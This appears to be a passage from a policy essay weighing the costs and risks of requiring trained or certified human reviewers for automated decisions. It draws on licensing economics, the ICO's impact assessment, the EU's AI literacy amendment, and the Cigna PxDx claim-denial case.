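Economists have studied a stricter requirement, the occupational licence, which people must hold before they may do a job. Hartley and Kleiner (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, compiled surveys from 44 countries, where the share of workers who need a licence ranges from about 14% in Denmark to more than 40% in India and South Africa. Licensed workers earned 6% to 19% more than comparable workers without a licence. Some of this difference may reflect abilities that the surveys did not measure. But *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries*, which compares occupations within the same American state and year, also found that wages rise by 3.3% for every 10% increase in restrictions. Most research finds that licensing also reduces employment.

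If reviewers' pay rose by 6% to 19%, the cost of a 15-minute review, excluding training, would rise from £7.50 to between £7.95 and £8.93. The small lender's cost per review could rise far more. Its officer might spend only five hours a year on reviews, but a licence that made her attractive to other employers could raise her pay for every hour she works. If she works 1,700 hours a year, a 6% rise would cost the lender £3,060, or £153 for each of its 20 reviews.

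Licensing does not always give customers better service. In *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, Hall, Hicks and colleagues (2026) compared trips in New York City with trips in New Jersey, and trips in Houston before and after the city relaxed its licensing rules. They could make these comparisons because Uber assigns drivers largely by how close they are, so chance mostly determines whether a passenger gets a licensed driver. They found no consistent evidence that licensing improved results for passengers. In Houston, drivers who joined after the change differed markedly from licensed drivers in age and experience, but had similar ratings and drove similarly.

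Results for other occupations vary. The Institute for Justice, an American group that campaigns against many licensing laws, tabulates earlier research in its *Appendix C*. The table lists a positive effect for midwives, measured by maternal mortality, and a negative one for teachers, measured by pupils' test scores. Barrios (2022) found that requiring roughly an extra year of university study had no effect on how quickly accountants were promoted or how long they stayed at a firm.

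The Uber study is only a partial guide to human review. Passengers can rate a driver a minute after the trip, so Uber can find bad drivers without requiring a licence. A refused applicant cannot rate the reviewer in this way. Checking reviewers before they start might therefore add more than checking drivers does, although employers could also find bad reviewers by testing whether they catch planted errors.

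Most of the proposals for reviewers are also much less strict than licensing. Under Levitina's standards or Article 26(2) of the AI Act, the employer decides who is competent, so reviewers don't need an outside body's permission to work. That should limit the effect on wages and the supply of reviewers. A law that reserved reviews for holders of a new certificate would carry more of the risks of licensing, and some of its supporters would have a financial interest in it. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing* (2026) describes the typical alliance as one of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists favoured restrictions on alcohol in the United States for moral reasons, and bootleggers favoured them because they made smuggling profitable. Privacy campaigners might similarly find themselves allied with companies that sell courses and with staff who already hold the certificate.

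Nobody can yet put reliable figures on these effects for reviewers. Even for established licences, the first study to estimate both costs and benefits at the level of individual firms appeared only in January 2026, according to *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (2026), which covers 38 occupations.

### What the ICO counted

*Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the UK regulator, the ICO, estimates that 44,000 UK businesses use automated decision-making. It estimates that reading the ICO's guidance would cost each business £111, or about £4.9 million in total. The ICO assumed that a manager would read the 14,184 words at 75 words a minute, which takes about three hours and ten minutes, at £35 an hour. It accepts that £111 is probably too low for large organisations, where several teams will have to read the guidance.

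The assessment includes no estimate of the cost of training reviewers. The ICO found no additional "administrative costs", but that category covers only the cost of supplying information and expressly excludes training. The ICO mentions other costs, such as fairness testing, record keeping and changes to policies and contracts, but does not estimate them. It attributes most of them to the legislation because, in its view, the guidance only explains existing duties.

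That reasoning works badly for reviewers, because the expectation that they be trained appears in the draft guidance but not in the UK legislation. A bank that pays for a course after reading the draft is responding to the guidance, whatever the ultimate legal basis for the training.

The omitted cost could be large. If each of the 44,000 businesses trained one person at the assumed £1,000 a year, the annual cost would be £44 million, nine times the one-off cost of reading the guidance. Some businesses already train their reviewers, which would lower the additional cost, but large businesses would have to train many people, which would raise it.

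The ICO was less strict about attributing benefits. Its summary lists a saving of £4.7 million a year on legal advice among the benefits to businesses, although a footnote explains that the saving comes from the legislation, not the guidance. A legislature could not use this assessment to decide whether better reviewers are worth their cost, because it does not estimate what the reviewers would cost or put a monetary value on the harm to people from wrong decisions that reviewers might prevent.

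### The EU's change of mind on AI literacy

The EU has already weakened one broad training duty, partly because of what it cost. From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required all providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy", as quoted in *Digital Omnibus Package Series* on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The duty applied whatever the risk, so it covered a bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements as well as a bank that used AI to score borrowers.

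| Version of Article 4 | Who has the main duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from February 2025 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | The Commission and national governments | "Encourage" providers and deployers to ensure it |
| Final text, July 2026 | Providers and deployers | "Take measures to support the development of AI literacy" |

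The Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026) reproduces a recital giving the Commission's reasons. The Commission said that a "one-size-fits-all solution" did not suit every kind of company, which made the duty ineffective, and that it created an extra burden, particularly for smaller enterprises.

Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the Commission expected this change to save businesses €222.75 million a year. That was more than half of the maximum saving it claimed for all its amendments to the AI Act. The estimate is rough. The Commission assumed that 222,750 companies each spent an average of €1,000 a year complying with Article 4, beyond the training they would have given anyway. It had asked a group of companies about their costs but received only 44 responses, nearly half of them from companies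 with more than 750 employees. The calculation also left out companies with fewer than ten staff, although reducing the burden on small firms was one of the main reasons for the change.

The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. The Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) disputes that they are merely technical. It calls the savings estimates for the wider package "overly simplistic and one-sided" and says negative effects could outweigh the savings.

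Just over half of the companies that responded had paid extra because they could not tell what Article 4 required, although they were already teaching their staff about AI. A vague competence standard for reviewers could cause the same waste. A bank that does not know what "necessary" means may buy a second course, or a lawyer's opinion, to be safe.

Telecoms companies supported the Commission's proposal, while the European consumer organisation BEUC and a committee representing European doctors opposed it. The EU's data protection authorities thought a duty merely to encourage training would undermine the requirement's effectiveness, according to Inside Privacy's *European Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus*. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked lawmakers to keep the employers' duty and said that any new duty on governments should "complement,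 not replace" it.

The *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026) from ACT, a trade association for app developers, took a similar view. It welcomed the change and argued that practical training resources can help small firms more than "ill-defined legal duties". But it said organisations should remain responsible for ensuring that their own staff understand the technology.

The European Union's final text, which took effect in late July 2026, left the duty with companies but made it easier to meet. Companies must still consider their staff's knowledge and experience, how they will use the system and whom it will affect, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission and the member states must support companies' efforts, especially those of small firms, and the Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply.

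A regulator can therefore still object if a bank does nothing to teach its loan officers about AI. But it would struggle to object under Article 4 that a particular officer knows too little, and her knowledge is what matters to the applicant whose file she reviews. The amendment left intact the competence duty in Article 26(2), but that duty does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027, so the regulator would have to wait until then to make this objection.

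The change to Article 4 is good evidence that legislatures find broad training duties hard to defend. It is weaker evidence about a narrow rule for reviewers, because most of the companies in the Commission's calculation probably make no automated decisions about people's loans, jobs or benefits, and a reviewer requirement would cost them nothing.

### Scaling, sharing and the cost of errors

A legislature can reduce the cost by scaling duties to the stakes of the decision, as Canada does for federal departments. The duties should not depend on the size of the reviewer's employer. An applicant wrongly refused a loan loses as much at a small lender as at a large bank, so small lenders should not be exempt, even though an exemption would be simple.

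Small organisations could also share reviewers. If 100 lenders with 20 cases each used the same trained person, she would review 2,000 cases a year and her training would cost 50p per case instead of £50. She would need the authority to change each lender's decisions, and each lender would remain legally responsible for them. She would also have to understand the lenders' systems, which is realistic if most of them buy the same software but not if each uses a different model. Alternatively, a trade association could run a shared course, and each lender could add a short lesson on its own system. This would save less, because every lender would still have to release someone to attend.

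The most important reply to the cost objection is that wrong decisions cost money too. In the earlier example, a bank's software wrongly refused 50 of 1,000 applicants. Reviewer A overrode refusals at random and corrected about 2.5 errors, while Reviewer B corrected 35. Suppose A is untrained and takes two minutes per file, while B is trained and takes 15. A's work costs £1,000, or £400 per corrected error, and B's costs £8,000, or about £229 per corrected error.

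Reviewer A is therefore cheaper than B but costs more per corrected error, even before counting the bank's losses on the 47.5 loans that A wrongly approved. The comparison assumes that time and training turn someone like A into someone like B, which the experiments do not guarantee. If B caught only 15 errors, each correction would cost £533.

Whether £229 is worth paying depends on whose losses are counted. The man who needs a van for his work could lose more than that in a week without one, while the bank loses only its profit on his loan. The ICO observes more generally that individuals often suffer the delays, stress and unfair outcomes of faulty automated decisions, while the organisations that use the systems do not. This is the usual economic case for regulation, because an organisation that does not suffer from its errors will spend too little on preventing them.

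A requirement would move some of that cost to the organisation, which would pass part of it on. The GDPR normally forbids charging a person for exercising the right to human intervention, so a bank would have to recover the money from its customers in general, through slightly higher interest rates. At £8 per review, with one reviewed refusal for every three loans granted, this would come to about £2.67 per loan. A public authority has no such customers, so it would need a larger budget or people would wait longer.

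### Full automation as the cheaper choice

Where the law allows full automation, as UK law now does for most significant decisions, an employer can also use fewer reviewers if they are expensive.

Suppose a British bank refuses 100,000 applicants a year and that 2% of them would ask for a review. It can review every refusal in advance, or automate them all and review only the 2,000 that people challenge. With 15-minute reviews, the assumed figures give:

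| | Review every refusal | Automate and review on request | Saving from automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained reviewers | £750,000 | £15,000 | £735,000 |
| Trained reviewers | £800,000 | £16,000 | £784,000 |

The bank could already save a lot of money by automating, and a training requirement would increase that saving by less than 7%. A rule on reviewing time could have a much larger effect. If untrained officers now spend two minutes on each refusal, their work costs the bank £100,000 a year. A law that required trained officers to spend 15 minutes on each would raise this to £800,000, and many banks would probably stop reviewing refusals in advance.

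That would be an improvement for applicants whose scores now get only a two-minute glance, because the bank would have to tell them about the automation and offer a later review.

Applicants who now get a genuine review before the decision would lose a great deal if the bank reviewed only the refusals that people challenged. If 5% of the 100,000 refusals are wrong, 5,000 people should have received a loan. Reviewers who saw every file and caught 70% of errors would get loans for 3,500 of them. If people challenged only 2% of refusals, and wrongly refused applicants were no more likely to complain than others, 100 of the 5,000 would complain and about 70 would get their loan. People with a good case are probably more likely to complain, but all 5,000 would have to do so for the two systems to correct the same number of errors.

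A law can avoid making this worse by setting the same standard for review before a decision and review after a complaint. Amendment 110 covered only the first, so a bank could have escaped it by automating its decisions and giving the complaints to untrained staff.

It is unclear how many organisations would switch. The ICO cites a 2024 Bank of England survey in which only 2% of the uses of automated decision-making in British finance were fully autonomous. Banks could therefore still remove many human roles, but they evidently had reasons to keep them, and the old prohibition may have been only one. An experienced officer can spot fraud or save a profitable customer. The ICO also reports that 91% of UK adults have concerns about computers making important decisions without human input, which might discourage banks from advertising fully automated decisions.

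Controllers in the EU are less free to switch to full automation, because they still need one of the three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the Article 29 Working Party's strict reading of the contract exception, the cost of trained staff might not justify automating. A legislature can also ban full automation for the most serious decisions, as the Platform Work Directive does for closing workers' accounts.

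## Whether a requirement would turn into paperwork

An employer that keeps its reviewers can still buy them the cheapest course that satisfies the law. The reviewers would then have certificates but keep confirming whatever the software produced. This is formalism, which means meeting a rule on paper without achieving its purpose.

Critics have three worries about a qualification requirement becoming a formality. Organisations may collect certificates instead of making sure reviews are careful. The certificates may protect organisations from regulators and courts. And when a decision is wrong, people may blame the certified reviewer and overlook the organisation that set the reviewer's working conditions. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others.

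### Certificates in place of careful review

A regulator can easily check whether a bank has assigned a loan officer to review refusals and whether she took a course, but it is much harder to check whether she thinks about the files. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a mathematical paper on liability for AI, therefore calls procedure "a poor proxy" for the ability to override a system. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This shows that qualified people can defer to a machine, but not whether less qualified people would have done so more often.

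Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, thinks regulators cannot verify reviewers' ability and favors contracts in which a supplier promises to pay if its work fails. Such contracts do not suit loan refusals, because an applicant cannot negotiate with the bank over the quality of its reviewers. Bauer is also too pessimistic about verification, since an outsider can measure at least part of a reviewer's ability by planting errors for the reviewer to find.

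Organisations have a reason to advertise their reviewers even if the reviewers achieve nothing. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how clean their products are. It cites a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. Wilson and colleagues therefore want readers to ask what effect the person has and whether there is evidence of it. They criticise language and do not measure how often companies mislead, but their question applies to certificates too. A bank could pay for a course and then describe its decisions as "reviewed by a qualified officer", which sounds better than "reviewed by an officer", even if the reviews had not improved.

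### Certificates as a shield

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how paperwork can count as compliance. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left much of its meaning open. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman called these "symbolic structures" because they display commitment to the law whether or not they change how an employer treats people.

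Edelman's most troubling claim was that, as these structures spread and came to look like ordinary good practice, courts began to treat their existence as evidence of fair treatment without checking whether they worked. She and several colleagues later examined about a thousand federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers in this way, which meant that employers had helped to decide what the law required of them.

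Law professor Ari Waldman similarly argued in *Privacy Law's False Promise* that companies responded to vague privacy duties with policies, training sessions and impact assessments, which they could show to a regulator while changing their products little. An open competence standard for reviewers is also vague. If nobody defines "necessary competence", companies that sell courses will offer their own definition, and a busy regulator may accept it.

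Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight that the policies require. The policies then create a false sense of security, because an agency can answer criticism of a faulty system by pointing to the official who checks its results. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases.

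A qualification rule could make officials better at reviewing decisions if the training worked. If it did not, the false security would get worse, because agencies could answer critics more convincingly by pointing to a qualified official. It is hard to judge from Green's survey how much this matters, because a study of policies cannot show how many agencies would have abandoned a faulty system if they had no official to check it. Some might have used it without any check.

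The Amsterdam appeal judges did not accept Uber's use of human reviewers as a defence, but Uber had offered little proof of the reviewers' expertise. It is less clear how the judges would have ruled if Uber had submitted a full set of certificates.

### Blame for the certified reviewer

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts blamed the operators, although a misleading indicator light had led them to think an open valve was shut.

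Green sees the same risk in oversight policies, which can move responsibility from the officials who choose an algorithm to the front-line staff who use it. A certificate could move even more responsibility onto those staff. If a bank's officer confirms a bad refusal, the bank can tell the applicant, the press and perhaps an employment tribunal that it taught her about automation bias and she ignored the lesson.

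The bank remains responsible to the applicant under the GDPR, but it can discipline the officer. She may find it hard to prove that 300 files a day made careful work impossible. She would deserve some blame if she had ample time and authority and never opened the files.

### Cigna's doctors

The American health insurer Cigna is a good test of the objection that a qualification requirement would turn into paperwork, because its reviewers were all doctors and few laws could demand a stronger credential. In March 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

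Cigna used a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). The software compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. It sent the mismatches to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signed the refusals in batches. Former employees said these doctors did not see the patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50 refusals.

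At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, each claim would have averaged less than ten seconds. So if the number of claims in Cigna's internal spreadsheet is right, the reviews were extremely short even if the 1.2-second average is several times too low.

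The system made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse cheaper claims. According to former executives, a nurse's check followed by a doctor's review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many of these claims without review. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Reviewing each claim individually would probably have cost more than it saved. When doctors actually reviewed claims before refusing them, the requirement had therefore protected patients from having cheap claims refused, though it also led Cigna to pay for some tests that patients may not have needed.

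Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, received one of the refusals for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he was deficient in vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor rejected his appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, a doctor from outside Cigna reviewed his records and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. All three reviewers were doctors, so a rule that only required reviewers to be doctors would have allowed the two bad reviews as well as the good one.

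### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna said in a published rebuttal that PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it paid 94% of the claims automatically, and that the refusals made up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. Cigna said nobody lost care, because patients had already been treated, and that their doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It said most patients who had used a provider in its network would not face a bill, and it denied that its own doctors had any incentive to refuse claims.

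These points suggest less harm, because a wrongly refused blood test harms a patient far less than a wrongly refused cancer drug. But the 94% figure is not evidence that the doctors reviewed the remaining 6%, the claims for which Cigna needed a doctor.

Cigna defended the reviews in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their case. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its medical directors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. It said they could work efficiently because the policies already reflected medical research. This is a reasonable defence of the list, since reading a patient's whole file may add little if the only question is whether a code appears on it. But a clerk or a computer can check for a code, and Cigna's letters carried a doctor's signature.

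Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue on 31 March 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors operated the software. Drozd rejected this reading of the plans, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

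At this stage, Drozd considered only whether the patients' claims were plausible, not whether Cigna did what they allege. Drozd dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Two kinds of claim survived. One is that Cigna breached its duty under federal workplace benefits law to act in its members' interests. The other relies on California's unfair competition law and on a state rule that reserves these decisions for licensed clinicians. SB 1120 later added limits on AI to that rule.

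The credential requirements in the plans and in state law gave the patients a legal argument. Without those requirements, Cigna could have replied that nobody had promised the patients a doctor's decision.

The case has moved slowly, and the courts have not yet decided whether the reviews were lawful. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the timetable both sides proposed, Cigna has until January 2027 to respond. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

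Regulators reacted faster, although an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing either. The process drew scrutiny even though the doctors were licensed. By May 2023, a committee of the House of Representatives had asked Cigna for documents and several state insurance regulators wanted a closer look, according to a follow-up by ProPublica. Both organisations that accredit American health insurers had opened investigations.

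### Credentials without time

If ProPublica's account is right, the Cigna case is strong evidence that a credential cannot ensure careful review when the employer leaves no time for it. The threat of discipline by a licensing board apparently mattered less to Cigna's doctors than the company's system, which included a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

A licence is also a fairly low standard. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum identified 12 insurance company doctors who had made several malpractice payments, made one of more than $1 million, or been disciplined by a state medical board. Twelve doctors are too few to show that insurers' doctors are worse than others, but each could have satisfied a rule that required only a licence.

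Debby Day's experience shows what can happen to a reviewer who takes longer. Day worked for almost 17 years as a medical director at Cigna, where she reviewed cases individually rather than signing them in bulk. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes mistakes she said she found in the files that nurses prepared. In one file, a nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn baby's. In another, the nurse had recommended refusing a neck scan as unnecessary, when the patient had injured a hip.

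In October 2020, Cigna told Day to raise her productivity score to at least 70% or risk dismissal. The journalists worked out a formula that reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors on the company's spreadsheet:

score = (number of cases × time allotted per case) ÷ hours worked

Cigna's spreadsheet listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. A doctor who handled only such requests and never took a break could spend at most about 5 minutes and 43 seconds on each and still score 70%. At eight minutes each, the score would fall to 50%, and finding an error would not raise it.

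Cigna disputes much of this. It called Day a disgruntled former employee and said its doctors are not allowed to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. It described the four minutes as the average time its doctors took, whereas Day understood it as a maximum, and said the formula might be wrong. If Day's account is accurate, it supports both sides of the argument about qualifications. Her medical knowledge helped her find errors that would have harmed patients, but her employer treated the time she spent on them as a performance problem.

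The case also shows how blame can be split between an organisation and its reviewers. The lawsuit names Cigna companies as defendants, so legal responsibility has stayed with the organisation. ProPublica, however, named three medical directors and published how many refusals each had signed, although, as far as its report shows, they had no control over the design of PxDx. They only partly fit the idea of a moral crumple zone, because each had signed tens of thousands of refusals and had the training to know what a medical review involves.

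The case cannot show what Cigna would have done without a credential requirement, because it includes no comparable insurer that was free to use untrained reviewers. Cigna might have let the software refuse claims with no signature, and perhaps extended the system to expensive treatments. Or it might have told patients openly that a computer had refused their claim, which could have led more of them to appeal (Cigna expected only 5% to do so). Insurers whose doctors read every file also rarely make the news, so one scandal cannot show how often licensed reviewers do their job properly.

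### Token review without a standard

Token review also happens where the law sets no qualifications for reviewers. At many of the employers the ICO interviewed, managers barely looked at low-scoring candidates, and no statute specified who should review them. The objection that a requirement would turn into paperwork therefore counts against it only if the requirement would make token review worse.

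A requirement could take money away from the reviews themselves. The £1,000 assumed earlier for a year's training would pay for about 33 hours of a reviewer's time, a small loss for a large bank. A bigger danger is that training records will satisfy a regulator that would have questioned a bank without them.

Supporters of documented standards can reply that records make failures visible. The Cigna case partly supports this. Journalists discovered the bulk refusals because Cigna had recorded how many cases each doctor handled, and the patients' lawyers now have millions of pages to search. But the records that exposed the refusals were about workload. A file of medical licences would have shown only that every reviewer was qualified. A law that requires controllers to document their reviewers should therefore cover cases per day and time per case as well as training, so that regulators can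 spot such problems without waiting for someone else to obtain a company's internal records.

### Designs that reduce each problem

A credential can serve as a minimum, alongside duties to give reviewers enough time, authority and protection from retaliation. The details of those duties matter because too little time, too little authority and fear of retaliation each need a different remedy.

| Problem | Rule that would reduce it | Remaining weakness |
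|---|---|---|
| Certificates replace careful review | Caseload limits, records of time per case, and planted errors in the ordinary queue | Reviewers can leave a file open without reading it, and employers can plant easy errors |
| Certificates shield the organisation | Missing records count against the organisation, but complete records do not prove that a review was genuine | Organisations cannot be sure in advance that they have done enough |
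| The certified reviewer takes the blame | The organisation stays liable, and reviewers may record that they lacked time or authority without being punished | A careless reviewer could use this as an excuse |

The rule against shielding leaves organisations less sure when they have complied, and they like certificates partly because they want that certainty. Lord Knight raised the same problem with judging human involvement case by case. A legislature could offer organisations more certainty in return for better evidence. For example, it could presume that a bank's reviews are genuine if an outside body has tested them with planted errors within the past year and the reviewers caught an agreed share. An applicant should still be able to rebut the presumption by showing that nobody read his file.

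Protection for reviewers works best if they can use it before anything goes wrong. A loan officer with 300 files to review in a day could mark some "not reviewed", and the bank would then have to find more time or treat those refusals as solely automated. She would not have to sign a decision she had not made, and the bank could not later claim that she had made it. Her bonus and her job must not depend on how few files she marks, or she will soon stop marking them.

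Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify that use and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan through a democratic process. This would prevent an agency from using a nominal reviewer to excuse a system it should never have bought. It would also put responsibility on the managers who choose the system and set the caseload.

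A private bank has no voters to approve its plans, but a data protection authority could do a similar job. Article 36 of the GDPR already requires a controller to consult the authority if an impact assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot reduce. Consumer organisations could also comment. Levitina warns that consulting affected people directly may become a formality, and thinks a representative body could do it better, although such bodies have limited resources.

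The justification could become paperwork too if the bank only had to describe its reviewers. The bank should have to test its loan officers by having them review old refusals with known errors, at the pace it intends to set. If they miss most of the errors, the bank should have to change the caseload, the training or the software before it refuses anyone.
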